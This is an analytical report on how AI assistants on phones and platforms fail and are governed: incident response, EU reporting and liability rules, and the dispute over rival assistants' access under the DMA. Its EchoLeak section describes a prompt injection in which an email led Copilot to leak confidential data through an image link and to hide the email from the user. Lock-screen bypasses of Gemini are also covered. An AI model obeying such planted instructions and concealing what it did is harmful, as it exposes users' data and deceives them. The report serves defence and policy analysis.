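No single company controls updates to Android phones. Google writes a fix, but the phone's manufacturer usually has to adapt it and send it out, and sometimes a mobile network tests it first. In 2015, Daniel Thomas, Alastair Beresford and Andrew Rice at the University of Cambridge estimated that, on average over the previous four years, about 88% of Android devices were exposed to at least one of 11 known critical vulnerabilities. Google now updates parts of Android directly, and several manufacturers promise seven years of updates for their expensive phones. Cheaper phones often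 get far fewer. Google stopped issuing patches for Android 12 in 2025.

An old phone can therefore use an up-to-date cloud model while its operating system has known security flaws. Those flaws matter because the sandbox and permission checks that confine an assistant are part of the operating system. Google currently limits its most powerful automation to recent phones, but the same problem could arise as those phones age.

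### Patching in a hurry

AI is also making it harder to choose between speed and caution. Pureinfotech's *Microsoft says Windows 11 security updates will include more fixes* reports that Microsoft now considers waiting riskier because AI helps attackers find and exploit flaws much faster. As a result, Microsoft expects its monthly updates to grow.

But when organisations rush to patch flaws that AI has found, the fixes can cause new glitches, according to *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, an Associated Press report from November (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026). AI had recently helped find serious vulnerabilities in PHP, a programming language behind many websites. On 17 November, an internal network at the US National Security Agency went down. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said patching after the PHP warning had caused some systems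 to "not come back up".

Clayton's remark is the report's clearest evidence for a link between flaws found by AI and a particular outage. The agency mentioned only scheduled maintenance. On the same day, an internal update at Apple disrupted the App Store and Apple Music, but Grantham-Philips and colleagues don't connect that update with AI. The government and the companies saw no evidence that the month's outages were linked.

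When criminals are already exploiting a flaw, releasing the fix slowly leaves most devices exposed while the company watches the first few. A new assistant capability, such as reading another kind of personal data, can almost always wait a few weeks. Platform owners could therefore release urgent fixes quickly and new capabilities slowly, but they often put both in the same update. Windows' monthly security updates, for example, also contain other changes and include everything from earlier months. Microsoft can keep a new feature switched off after its code arrives, but users who want the security fix must install the whole update.

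## What happens when the assistant fails on millions of devices?

In the summer of 2026, Google Messages, the texting app on many Android phones, sent some people's old texts to the wrong recipients. Users complained for weeks before Google confirmed the fault, which affected people who had moved to a new phone. *Google is fixing that embarrassing Messages bug that sent old texts* (Keverenge, 2026) reported that the fix would need several more weeks to reach everyone. AI did not cause this fault, but an assistant that can send texts could fail in the same way, and its maker would also have to confirm the fault and get a fix to everyone.

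### The steps of a response

Security teams call this work incident response. A very large install base makes some of the steps easier and others harder.

1. Notice the fault. With so many users, somebody will soon run into even a rare fault. But the complaints arrive among millions of others, and people describe the same fault in different words.
2. Confirm it. Staff have plenty of cases to compare, from many kinds of phone and many languages. An AI model may also answer correctly when they repeat the request.
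3. Contain it, which means stopping further harm before anyone has found a proper solution. One change on a server can protect everybody. If the fault is on the devices, some of them will be switched off or years out of date.
4. Repair it. One correction serves all users, but it can also break something for the many people who never had the problem.
5. Tell those affected. A platform owner can put a notice on every screen, which few other companies can do. It may not know which screens to choose.
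6. Report it to the authorities. A company with users everywhere has to deal with many regulators and deadlines, though it also has the lawyers to do so.
7. Learn from it. The company has a lot of data to study, while outsiders usually learn only what it publishes.

Privacy makes the first and fifth steps harder. If a model runs on the phone and sends nothing back, its maker can't see the mistakes and doesn't know who received them.

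### Apple's false headlines

In December 2024, Apple Intelligence summarized a BBC notification with the false claim that Luigi Mangione, the man accused of killing UnitedHealthcare's chief executive, had shot himself. The summary appeared next to the BBC's logo. Willison (2024) noted that the same feature had shortened a New York Times headline about an arrest warrant for Benjamin Netanyahu to "Netanyahu arrested".

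The BBC complained to Apple that month and got no answer until January, according to the BBC's *Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts*. The errors continued in the meantime. AppleInsider's *Apple Intelligence summaries are still screwing up headlines* describes a 2 January summary that reported Luke Littler had won the world darts championship when he had only won a semi-final.

Apple first acknowledged the problem on 6 January. Silicon UK's *Apple To Update AI After False Headlines Reported* reports that Apple promised to make it clearer when AI had written a summary but said it didn't plan to suspend the feature. Ten days later, Apple turned the summaries off for news and entertainment apps, at first only in test versions. Everyone else could get the change on 27 January, when Apple released iOS 18.3, according to MacRumors' *Apple Releases iOS 18.3 With Visual Intelligence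 and Notification Summary Improvements* (2025).

Apple could have answered the BBC sooner, but the design also made a quick response difficult. Willison understood that the phone itself wrote the summaries, using Apple's 3-billion-parameter model. If so, Apple had no faulty summaries on its servers to examine. Each phone summarised its own notifications, so neither Apple nor the BBC could tell how many people had read the false claim about Mangione, or send those people a correction.

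Apple's notification summaries for news returned in July 2025 in a test version of iOS 26. AppleInsider's *Apple brings back notification summaries for news in iOS 26* reported that only the news category had a warning, in red, that a summary may change a headline's meaning. Users had to choose whether to turn the feature on and could report bad summaries to Apple, according to 9to5Mac's *iOS 26 beta 4 re-enables Apple Intelligence notification summaries for news apps*. 9to5Mac's *iOS 26 brought back a controversial AI feature, here’s what’s new* reported that the feature stayed in the finished system.

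The reporting option was an improvement because it gave Apple a way to find errors it couldn't otherwise see. The warning is less useful, since readers who follow it and check the original headline no longer need the summary. Without a published error rate, it's hard to know whether the summaries had become more accurate or just came with a better disclaimer.

The press freedom group Reporters Without Borders had wanted Apple to keep the feature off until there was "zero risk" of a false headline. No company can meet that standard with a language model. Jonathan Bright of the Alan Turing Institute told the BBC that firms have no systematic way to guarantee this, apart from human oversight. A more practical demand would have been for Apple to publish a maximum error rate and stay below it.

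### Two failures in Microsoft's workplace assistant

The next two incidents happened in Microsoft 365 Copilot, which works with an organisation's email and documents. Although it isn't part of Windows, it reads private data for many people and Microsoft can change it centrally, so Microsoft's response to these failures is a reasonable guide to how a company would handle a similar fault in a system-level assistant.

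#### EchoLeak

In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found that a single email could make Copilot leak an organisation's confidential data, and they told Microsoft privately. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs how the attack got past one safeguard after another.

The email's instructions looked like an ordinary business request, so Microsoft's injection filter let them through. When an employee later asked Copilot a question, its answer included an image whose web address contained the confidential data. The image loaded automatically, which sent the data out. Microsoft had blocked images from unknown sites, but the attack went through a Teams service it trusted. The attacker had also instructed Copilot not to mention the email, so the employee would have seen at most a broken image.

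Hardly any victims would have noticed that, however many there were. The response began only because researchers went looking for the flaw.

Microsoft had started working on the problem by April, finished a fix on its servers in May and published an advisory on 11 June. Customers didn't have to install anything, and Microsoft found no evidence that criminals had used the attack. Microsoft was in a good position to check, because stolen data would have passed through its own Teams service, but outsiders couldn't repeat the search.

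Four months is a long time to fix a service that Microsoft can change on any day, even though several safeguards needed work. Secrecy during those months kept the method away from criminals. It also meant that a law firm with very sensitive files couldn't make an informed decision to stop using Copilot while Microsoft prepared the fix.

#### The confidential emails

Organisations can label an email as confidential and set rules to stop Copilot from processing it. On 21 January 2026, customers discovered that Copilot was summarising such emails anyway if they were in the Sent Items or Drafts folder. Neowin's *Microsoft is uploading your confidential emails to Copilot for summarization* reports that Microsoft blamed a programming error and began releasing a fix in stages on 10 February.

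Inboxes were unaffected, but a sent reply often includes the message it answers. TechRadar therefore presumes, in *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot*, that Copilot could also read some incoming mail. Microsoft later said a configuration update had reached its enterprise customers worldwide, according to the technology news site DIGIT.

CPO Magazine's *Bug in Copilot AI Tool Creates Summaries of Confidential Emails* reports that the fault may have affected emails from before 20 February, and that its start date was unclear. Microsoft was informing affected customers, but without that date, they can't work out which emails may have been affected.

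Microsoft played the incident down, with some justification, since the emails were in the users' own folders and Copilot probably showed most people little more than what they had written. But the customers had explicitly told Copilot not to use those emails, the instruction failed without warning, and the customers had to discover the failure themselves. An owner who excludes an app from a phone assistant relies on the same kind of rule and has no IT department to test it.

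### Gemini on a locked phone

In summer 2026, someone holding another person's locked Android phone could get Gemini to send text and WhatsApp messages without the PIN, as *Google's Gemini lets strangers send messages from your locked Android phone* (Cluley, 2026) explains. No failure of Siri AI seems to be as well documented yet, but it has been public only since 14 September 2026 (AppleInsider, *iOS 27 is available to download to your iPhone right now*, 2026).

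The news site The Register had been receiving reports since May. By 17 July, Google had confirmed the fault and said a fix would go out that week. Similar lock-screen flaws had been turning up since September 2025. Privacy Guides' *Gemini is Allowing Attackers to Bypass the Android Lock Screen* (2026) adds that the fault wasn't limited to Google's own Pixel phones. It also describes a related flaw that Google said it had patched in 2024, though the researcher who found it says the patch was too narrow and the flaw remained in 2026.

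The attacker needed the phone itself, so nobody could attack a million people at once. People with a jealous partner or a prying colleague were most at risk. The attack worked even if the owner had disconnected Gemini from the messaging apps, and it left WhatsApp connected afterwards. Fixing the code wouldn't necessarily restore the owner's settings, so Google would also have to reset them or tell people to check them.

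| Incident | Who noticed | Until the company publicly acknowledged it | Until containment began | Until the fix or withdrawal was generally available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple's news summaries | Readers and publishers | Over 3 weeks | About 5 weeks, in test versions | About 6 weeks |
| EchoLeak | Security researchers | About 5 months | About 3 months | About 4 months |
| Copilot and confidential emails | Customers | About 4 weeks | 20 days | About 30 days |
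| Gemini on locked phones | Users and researchers | About 2 months | About 2 months, if Google kept to its schedule | Not known |

In all four cases, people outside the company noticed the fault first, but these are incidents that became public, and companies presumably catch many others themselves. Remedies came weeks or months after the first report, whereas OpenAI needed only hours to reduce GPT-4o's flattery once it had recognised the problem.

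### Ways to stop a fault

A server-side block is a change on the company's own computers, such as a new filter or a new instruction to the model. Microsoft used one against EchoLeak. A remote switch is a setting the company sends to devices to turn off something already installed. Google's list of apps that Gemini may operate can work this way, because Google should be able to stop Gemini from operating a banking app by removing the app from the list, without releasing a new version of Android. A device patch is new software that each device has to install.

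A company can withdraw a feature by any of these routes. Apple withdrew its news summaries through a system update, so people who put off the update could keep receiving them.

| Means | What it can stop | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Server-side block | Anything that passes through the company's servers | Doesn't reach a model that works offline |
| Remote switch | Functions that the company built to be switched off | Reaches only devices that are online |
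| Device patch | Almost any fault in the device's software | Many people install it late or never |
| Withdrawal | Every use of the feature, including good ones | Depends on one of the other three to reach users |

An invented example shows how much the choice matters. Suppose a fault makes an assistant send 10,000 messages a day to the wrong people, and the company decides to stop it. A server-side block that takes an hour lets through about 420 more. If a remote switch reaches half of the remaining devices every six hours, the total is about 3,600. If a patch reaches half of the remaining devices every week, it is about 100,000. (For the switch and the patch, the total is the number of errors per day times the halving time in days, divided by the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.69.)

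If an assistant can act, a remote switch seems worth building before anything goes wrong. It should be able to turn off one kind of action at a time. If the fault is in sending messages, staff can turn off only that, and people can still set timers and have their email read aloud. A single switch for the whole assistant would be simpler, but staff might hesitate to use it, particularly if blind or disabled users depend on the assistant to operate their phones.

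Offline phones need a different solution. The assistant's permission to do risky things could expire unless the phone has recently checked with the company. But an outage at the company that outlasted the permission would disable those abilities for everybody, and Microsoft's outage in November lasted almost a day. A permission that lasts several days would survive such an outage but would also leave a faulty assistant running longer on some phones.

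Whoever controls the switch can also misuse it, or press it by mistake. A company could reduce that danger by telling users what it has turned off and why, and by letting them see it in the settings. (The power to suspend a competitor's assistant raises a further problem, which is part of the DMA dispute.)

Users can sometimes contain a fault themselves. During the Gemini incident, Cluley advised people to turn off "Use Gemini without unlocking", or at least Gemini's permission to make calls and send messages from the lock screen. This worked immediately, but only for people who had heard about the problem.

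### What can be undone

Stopping a fault doesn't undo the messages the assistant has already sent. Apple lets users unsend an iMessage within two minutes, and an ordinary text message can't be recalled at all. Even if a service can delete a message from the recipient's phone, the recipient may have already read it, or their assistant may have copied it into an index.

Users can often recover deleted files, because many services keep them in a bin for about 30 days. But deleting a file on the phone may also remove it from the user's laptop and cloud storage, and a file that the assistant has overwritten may never reach the bin. A shop may refund a purchase, but no technical measure can reverse the disclosure of someone's diagnosis to a stranger.

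Designers can account for this by making an assistant's mistakes reversible. The assistant could hold each message for a minute before sending it, move files to the bin without being able to empty it, and save the old version of any document it edits. A delay would be irritating in a fast chat, so it would suit messages to new recipients or with long attachments better than quick replies such as "on my way".

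Repairing the damage on millions of devices also requires a record of what the assistant did. Suppose a bad update makes an assistant delete photos. If the company restored every photo deleted in the past week, it would bring back some that people had deleted on purpose, perhaps of a former partner. To restore only the photos the assistant deleted, the company needs a log that separates the assistant's actions from the user's. Windows separates them by giving each agent its own account.

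The log also has to last long enough. Android keeps its record of structured actions for seven days. In the confidential email case, 20 days passed between the first discovery and the start of the fix, so a seven-day log would have lost the earliest entries before anyone could use them.

### What companies have to report

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers hardware and software that can connect to other devices or networks, including phones and operating systems. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting and severe incidents that affect a product's security. This rule also applies to products that were already on sale. Most of the law's other requirements start on 11 December 2027.

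A manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning about the problem and a fuller notification within 72 hours. The final report is due within 14 days after a fix is available for a vulnerability, or within a month of the fuller notification for a severe incident. The reports go to a national security response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The manufacturer must also inform affected users.

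All four incidents began before these deadlines applied, but they help to show which failures the law would cover. Apple's false headlines involved no security breach. EchoLeak was a serious vulnerability, but Microsoft knew of no attacker who had exploited it, so the 24-hour duty probably wouldn't have applied. It probably wouldn't have applied to the lock-screen fault either, unless Google had reliable evidence that someone had used it maliciously.

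The confidential emails are harder to fit under the Act. A severe incident doesn't need an attacker, and it can include a failure to protect sensitive data. But the Act covers cloud processing only when it belongs to a product and the product needs it for one of its functions, and Copilot is largely a cloud service. A fault in the servers behind Siri AI would fit more easily, because Apple designed them as part of what its devices do.

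#### The AI Act's two rules

The EU's AI Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to death; serious harm to health, property, or the environment; a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; or a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights.

One reporting rule in the EU's AI Act applies to high-risk AI systems, such as those that rank job applicants or assess credit. The provider normally has 15 days to report an incident, but only 10 after a death and 2 for the most widespread incidents. The Act was due to cover these systems from 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed in 2026 to postpone this to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. A general assistant that books restaurants usually isn't high-risk, though it could become so if an employer used it to screen job applicants.

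The other rule applies to general-purpose models that pose a systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Since August 2025, companies that release such models have had to report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office "without undue delay", and the Commission has been able to enforce the requirement since August 2026.

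According to The Decoder, a technology news site, Apple Intelligence could fall into this group because it runs on hundreds of millions of devices. The site also reported in February 2026 that Apple hadn't signed the voluntary code of practice that explains how to comply. Training usually takes about six operations per parameter for each piece of text, so a model like Apple's on-device one, with 3 billion parameters, would need about 1.8 × 10²³ operations if trained on ten trillion pieces. That is less than 2% of the threshold, so Apple's model wouldn't qualify automatically, although the Commission can designate a smaller model because of its reach.

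#### Harms that neither law covers well

A false headline about a living person can mislead many readers and damage a newspaper's reputation without meeting either law's definition. A private text that an assistant sends to the wrong friend can also fall outside both definitions, unless it causes serious harm or breaks another law. The definitions also leave out near misses, such as a dangerous flaw that researchers find before criminals do. Aviation authorities collect reports of near misses because they reveal what might cause the next accident.

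Other harms are visible only across many outputs, so there is no single incident to report. AI Forensics' *On-Device Foundational Biases* (2026) tested how Apple's on-device model summarises text. Its summaries of 200 invented news stories mentioned the main character's ethnicity 53% of the time when that person was white, 64% when they were Black and over 80% when they were Hispanic or Asian.

The study also used 70,000 texts in which a pronoun could refer to either of two professions. The summaries assigned it to one of them in 77% of cases, and 67% of those assignments followed gender stereotypes. AI Forensics wrote the texts to be ambiguous, so the figures don't show how often this happens in real messages. Still, people who receive such a summary can't see the pattern without comparing thousands of them.

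The GDPR covers part of what the other two laws leave out. An organisation responsible for personal data must report a breach to its data protection authority within 72 hours, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. If the risk is high, it must also tell the people affected. If Copilot leaks a company's emails, that company is usually the responsible organisation, so Microsoft has to inform it first. The GDPR doesn't cover errors that involve no personal data, and an error in a summary isn't necessarily a breach.

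Public databases can record incidents that no law requires anyone to report, but they aren't always reliable. The OECD's *Google Gemini AI Vulnerability Exploited via Malicious Notifications on Android* (2026) covers the attack on Gemini through notifications, but the entry dates from June, about seven months after Google mitigated the attack. Its title could make readers think that criminals had used the attack, although the text credits researchers with discovering it. The OECD marks both this summary and the one in its *Microsoft Copilot AI Bug Exposes Confidential Emails by Bypassing Security Controls* (2026) as AI-generated.

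### Who answers for Siri AI?

Suppose Siri AI sends a hospital letter to the wrong Anna. The model may have misread the request because of a flaw in Google's Gemini, on which Apple bases its models, or in Apple's later training. Apple's software may instead have given the model an outdated address book, or the mail app's developer may have described its "send" action badly. The user sees only that Siri sent the letter, not which of these caused the mistake.

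Apple should be the first to answer to the user, because it chose the model, decided what data and powers to give it, and can switch the function off. The EchoLeak attack supports this view. The model followed instructions in a stranger's email, but the data got out through gaps in Microsoft's link filter, image-loading rules and Teams service. A company can close gaps like these without changing the model, whoever made it.

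Google would still have to deal with flaws that come from Gemini. If it corrects one in its own models, Apple's models won't change until Apple retrains or replaces them. The two companies compete in phones, yet each may need to tell the other about a weakness before attackers learn of it. From December 2027, the Cyber Resilience Act will require a manufacturer that finds a vulnerability in a component to inform the component's maker. Apple would then have to tell Google about any flaw it finds in a Google component it uses. It is less clear whether a model that Apple has retrained counts as a Google component.

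The AI Act divides responsibility differently. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies another company's general-purpose model counts as the provider of the new version if the modification takes more than about a third of the computing power used to train the original. Apple and Google haven't published the figures needed to determine which of them is responsible for Apple's largest models under this rule.

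For people who suffer damage, the EU's new Product Liability Directive is more useful. It applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software as a product. An injured person can claim against the manufacturer and, if a defective component caused the damage, against the component's maker as well. Apple couldn't avoid a claim by blaming Google. The directive covers injury, damaged property and the loss of private data, so it would help if Siri AI destroyed someone's family photos. It doesn't cover embarrassment, so the letter to the wrong Anna would probably fall outside it.

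The Siri AI app adds another supplier, since users can quickly switch from Siri, the default, to ChatGPT (Mendes, 2026, *Siri AI app lets users easily switch between Siri and ChatGPT*). Someone who later complains about a harmful answer will first have to remember which assistant gave it.

They may also have trouble proving what happened. Apple designed Private Cloud Compute to delete each request after answering it, which protects the user's privacy but removes evidence that could show whose software failed. The user's device can keep a record in the Apple Intelligence Report, but that covers at most the last seven days.

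## Should rival assistants get the same access as the platform's own?

An Android user who stopped trusting Gemini after the lock-screen fault of summer 2026 could install ChatGPT or another assistant. But as of December 2026, Android treats rival assistants as ordinary apps, so they lack most of the access that makes Gemini useful. The EU has ordered Google to change this by August 2027. Google objects that such rules make phones less secure, and Apple has kept Siri AI off iPhones in the EU because it doesn't want to give rivals the same access there.

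### What Article 6(7) requires

The duty to share access comes from Article 6(7) of the DMA, which covers Google's Android, Apple's iOS and iPadOS, and Microsoft's Windows, according to Wolters Kluwer's *All for one and one for none*. If one of these companies lets its own service use a function of the operating system, it must let other companies use that function for free, and the function must work as well for them as it does for its own service.

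The article requires equal access but doesn't specify how much access an assistant should have. If Google barred Gemini from pressing payment buttons, it wouldn't have to let rival assistants press them. A company that considers a function too dangerous for rival assistants can therefore comply by removing it from its own.

The one exception is that the company may take "strictly necessary and proportionate measures" to stop interoperability from compromising the integrity of the operating system, the virtual assistant or the functions involved. It must justify these measures.

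The dispute is largely about what "integrity" means. Suppose a stranger's email tricks an assistant into sending out the user's photos. The assistant had permission to read the photos and send email, and nobody altered the operating system. On a narrow reading, the operating system's integrity is intact even though the user's photos were stolen.

The Commission read the exception narrowly in March 2025, when it told Apple how to open iOS to other companies' watches and headphones. According to Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026), the Commission concluded that lawmakers had considered and rejected cybersecurity and data protection as justifications. It also ruled that a company can't exclude others simply because it doesn't trust them, since nobody else can verify that judgement. The European Commission's *EU Citizens Q&A* explains that the DMA's rules on installing apps mention users'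 security, so the absence of security from Article 6(7) looks deliberate.

A narrow reading is workable for headphones but much harder to defend for an assistant that can read email and spend money, because an attacker can use the assistant to do great harm without damaging the operating system.

### The Android decision of 16 July 2026

The European Commission opened its case on Android in January 2026, published draft measures on 27 April and adopted the final decision on 16 July. The decision is binding, and Google can challenge it in court. It carries no fines, because it explains how to comply and doesn't find that Google broke the law, according to the Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026). If Google ignored it, the Commission could open a separate case and impose a fine of up to 10% of its worldwide annual turnover, or 20% for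 repeated violations.

The decision covers 11 functions, five of which Google may reserve for certified assistants. The last column gives one example of what a malicious or badly made assistant might do with each function.

| Function | Can Google require certification? | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|
| Long press on the home button or navigation bar | No | Displays a fake login page over another app |
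| Wake word | No | Starts recording by mistake |
| Data that apps store on the device | Yes | Copies private data from many apps at once |
| Suggestions based on the user's situation | Yes | Builds a profile of what the user does all day |
| Live microphone, camera, screen and speakers | No | Eavesdrops on people nearby |
| Structured app actions | Yes | Sends messages the user didn't write |
| Screen automation | Yes | Buys something in a shopping app |
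| System settings | Yes | Silences calls the user is waiting for |
| AI models that come with the system | No | Uses Google's model to produce abusive content |
| Other companies' models on the device | No | Slows the phone or drains the battery |
| Running in the background | No | Keeps working when nobody is watching |

*Keeping the Gate* counts 12 functions because it lists access to Google's own apps separately, while the Commission includes Gmail, Calendar, Maps and several others under structured app actions.

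Google must also provide all of this on phones from other manufacturers, and it can't limit access to the phone's default assistant. When Gemini gets a new ability within one of the 11 functions, rivals must get it at the same time. The user has to consent. The app's developer also has to agree to access to stored data and structured actions, but for screen automation the European Commission mentions only the user's consent.

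Restricting the five functions is sensible, since most of them involve reading data from other apps or acting in them. Leaving live microphone and screen input unrestricted is more surprising, although the extra risk is limited because ordinary Android apps can already ask to use the microphone or record the screen. An uncertified assistant could still read a message in an encrypted chat off the screen, but it would need a certificate to get the same message from the phone's central index.

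#### Who certifies the rivals?

Google writes the conditions, which must be objective, apply equally to all applicants and concern only privacy, security and integrity. According to the Commission, both Google and independent third parties will certify assistants. But Wolters Kluwer points out that Google approves these third parties, can revoke certificates and appoints the body that hears appeals.

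Under the conditions outlined in the decision, an assistant has to be "adequately hardened against key agentic risks", and its developer has to keep up with new vulnerabilities and have procedures for checking how well the assistant resists them. That is a reasonable aim, but there is no agreed test of whether an assistant meets it. Researchers have measured how often particular attacks succeed against phone agents, but someone would still have to decide which attacks to test and how many failures are too many.

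Another condition is that the assistant can reason well enough to "interpret and act on user intent autonomously". This could work against safety. A company might want to offer a cautious assistant that reads messages aloud and acts only on exact instructions, but it could have trouble qualifying because it isn't independent enough.

Google must decide on each application within four weeks. That may be enough time to test one version of an assistant, but its developer can replace the model on its servers the day after getting the certificate. Unless the certifiers repeat their tests after major changes, users could be relying on results for a model the assistant no longer uses.

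#### Google's power to suspend a rival

Google can temporarily cut off a certified assistant from the restricted functions only with "a consistent body of evidence" that the assistant's practices could cause users serious and immediate harm. Wolters Kluwer objects that the decision doesn't set a standard for this evidence, and that Google's automated systems for detecting abusive apps have wrongly flagged harmless ones before.

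Somebody needs the power to suspend a hijacked assistant quickly, because a court hearing in three months won't help people whose bank statements it is sending out now. But Google would be suspending its own competitor. Suppose the same malicious email works on both Gemini and a certified rival. Google could suspend the rival within the hour and leave Gemini running while its engineers prepare a fix. Both decisions might be defensible, but the rival would still lose customers to Gemini that day. A quick review by someone other than Google would make the power easier to accept, particularly if Google also had to explain why it hadn't suspended Gemini.

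#### The deadlines

- By 1 February 2027, Google has to publish draft terms for certification, so that the Commission and other companies can comment.
- By 1 May 2027, it has to publish the final terms and start accepting applications.
- By 1 August 2027 at the latest, the functions have to be available, as part of Android 18.
- By 1 August 2028 at the latest, as part of Android 19, a phone has to be able to listen for several assistants' wake words at once.

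The April draft had set a date of 1 January 2027 for many of the functions. The delay gives engineers seven more months to build the protections, but it also extends the period in which Gemini has little competition.

### What Google and Apple object to

When the Commission opened the case in January, Clare Kelly, a competition lawyer at Google, said further rules "will compromise user privacy, security, and innovation". Kelly added that such rules often stem from competitors' complaints rather than consumers' needs. But Google's warning about orders placed without the user's confirmation is about its own assistant, Gemini, so it is as much a reason to restrict Gemini as to restrict its rivals.

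Apple (2026) made the security case in far more detail in a response to the April draft. It accused the Commission of "conducting a large-scale security and privacy experiment on European users". The measures don't apply to Apple, but it clearly feared the Commission would want something similar on iPhones.

Several of Apple's objections are technically sound. Encryption can't protect data from an assistant that is allowed to read it. An app that can draw over other apps can imitate a bank's login page. Apple also argues that people can't realistically keep track of what several assistants are permitted to do, which fits the research on how readily people approve permission prompts.

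Apple also argues, correctly, that only the operating system can enforce limits on every app at once. It adds that the company behind the operating system, unlike app makers, has an incentive to protect users, but this is too generous to platform owners. Apple turned AI features back on for some people who had refused them, and didn't let users exclude apps from Siri AI until after the launch.

Apple complained that the draft relied on consent alone and gave Google no way to exclude a company that misbehaved. But Fiona Scott Morton, an economist at the Brussels think tank Bruegel, writes in *Artificial-intelligence competition in Europe* (2026) that the draft already let Google set eligibility criteria. The final decision added formal certification and the power to suspend, which meet much of Apple's objection, at least for the five restricted functions.

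According to Wolters Kluwer, this contradicts the Commission's 2025 decision on Apple, which did not allow a gatekeeper to choose who benefits from Article 6(7). The most likely explanation it offers is that the Commission now considers AI agents riskier than headphones. If so, the Commission had a good reason to change its position, though Apple can fairly complain that the law seemed stricter a year earlier.

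### Why iPhones in the EU don't have Siri AI

Apple presented Siri AI on 8 June 2026 and announced the same day that it would not come to iPhones and iPads in the EU with that year's software. Apple Watches there will not have it either, because they need an iphone with Siri AI to run it. Apple's *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026) claims that regulators wanted the company to give any AI system "nearly unlimited access to a user's device".

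#### The Trusted System Agent

Apple's alternative is the Trusted System Agent, Apple software that would stand between a rival assistant and the rest of the phone. The rival would send the agent a request in ordinary language, and the agent would carry it out within limits set by the operating system. Apple outlined the general idea in its response on Android.

If the user asked a rival assistant when their sister's flight lands, the exchange would probably go like this:

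1. The rival assistant passes the question to Apple's agent.
2. The agent searches the user's messages and email on the phone.
3. It returns the arrival time, and the rival never sees the messages.
4. If the user then wants to text the sister, the rival asks the agent to send the message, and the agent can check with the user first.

This could improve privacy by limiting what the assistant receives to what the task needs, which current assistants mostly don't do. The research system Aura also puts a protected checkpoint between the assistant and the apps, so the general approach is plausible.

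But Apple describes the intermediary agent as "AI-native", so it would presumably use a language model to interpret requests and read the user's messages. An attacker could then try to hijack the agent instead of the rival assistant. The agent would also limit how good a rival could be. A company with a better model than Apple's would still depend on Apple's agent to find the right email, and users would blame the rival when the agent found the wrong one.

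Apple could answer much of this by routing Siri AI through the same agent. Siri AI and its rivals would then have the same access and protection, and Apple would have a strong reason to make the agent work well. In its announcement, Apple promises rivals the same capabilities as Siri AI but doesn't say that Siri AI would use the agent too.

#### Eighteen months

Apple had not built the agent when it asked the Commission to accept it. Apple wanted to launch Siri AI in the EU straight away and introduce the agent gradually over 18 months.

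The Commission calls this a request for an exemption. In a statement reproduced by Gruber (2026), its spokesperson Thomas Regnier said that Apple alone decided to withhold Siri AI, and that "EU rules are non negotiable". The Commission adds on its Q&A page that an exemption of "18+ months" would be illegal and might have strengthened Apple's position in a new market before anyone else could enter it.

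In an August post, Gruber (2026) takes Apple's side. According to Gruber, Apple sent a team that included engineers to Brussels to ask whether the agent would comply if Apple built it, and the Commission in effect told Apple to build it first and wait for competitors' comments. Apple didn't want to spend up to two years on a system for the EU alone and then learn that the work had been wasted.

The two sides also disagree about how detailed the proposal was. The post quotes a *Financial Times* report from July in which a Commission official says that Apple offered only a general concept. Gruber finds Apple more credible because the official was anonymous. That argument is weak, since the Commission itself says on its Q&A page that Apple developed no concrete proposal that would comply.

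Both accounts could be roughly true. Apple may have described its plan at length and still had no software for anyone to test. Under Article 8(3) of the DMA, a gatekeeper can ask the Commission whether its planned measures would be effective, although the Commission may decline to examine them. If Apple made such a request and published the technical description, outsiders could judge how concrete the proposal is.

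The July decision on Android also gives Apple an argument for similar safeguards. In June, Apple said it would have to open Siri AI's functions to any assistant, without essential protections. Five weeks later, the Commission allowed Google to restrict the most sensitive functions to certified assistants and to suspend dangerous ones. Apple has no automatic right to the same terms, but the Commission would find it difficult to explain why iPhones deserve less protection. Gruber can't imagine Apple accepting the Android measures and gives "unrestricted background execution" as an example, but the Commission's text lets Google set rules for background activity if they are transparent and apply equally to Google's own apps.

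#### The state of the talks

Tim Cook, then Apple's chief executive, and Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, held a video call on 30 June (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU tech chief and Tim Cook hold ‘constructive’ talks*). An EU spokesperson called the call constructive, but it didn't lead to a launch. By then, EU officials had received hundreds of emails accusing them of depriving Europeans of a new technology, according to the *Financial Times* report.

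iOS 27 came out in September without Siri AI for iPhones in the EU. In October, Bloomberg expected no launch before 2027 and suggested that Apple had counted on frustrated customers to put pressure on Brussels, according to Aymeric (2026), in *Siri AI*. On 8 December, Rhein-Zeitung's *Apple-Chef* (2026) reported that Cook's successor, John Ternus, wanted to make the assistant available to everyone but was holding to Apple's principles. Siri AI was still blocked.

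For now, the dispute has left EU iPhone users with neither Siri AI nor a rival that has similar access. They miss some useful functions but also avoid their risks.

### What the Mac says about Apple's argument

Macs in the EU do have Siri AI. *Siri AI en Europe* (Lefebvre, 2026) explains that the DMA's gatekeeper rules don't cover macOS, so Apple can offer its assistant on Macs without opening the same functions to rivals.

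This is consistent with Apple's stated objection, which is to the access it would have to give other companies. Apple has never claimed that Siri AI itself is unsafe. But the Mac case rules out EU privacy law and the technology itself as the reasons Siri AI is kept out of Europe.

The Mac also complicates Apple's case for restricting rival assistants on the iPhone. Mac users can install a program from almost anywhere and let it read the whole disk, record the screen and control other programs. With these permissions, rival assistants can do much of what Apple considers too dangerous on an iPhone. Apple sells Macs with Siri AI in the EU.

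Apple's best answer is that the iPhone should be safer than the Mac. Its software chief, Craig Federighi, argued this in an American court in 2021, testifying that "we have a level of malware on the Mac that we don't find acceptable". Phones also go everywhere with their owners, and many belong to people who would never change a security setting on a computer. These are good reasons to set stricter conditions for access on a phone than on a Mac, but they don't show that access would be unsafe however strict the conditions were.

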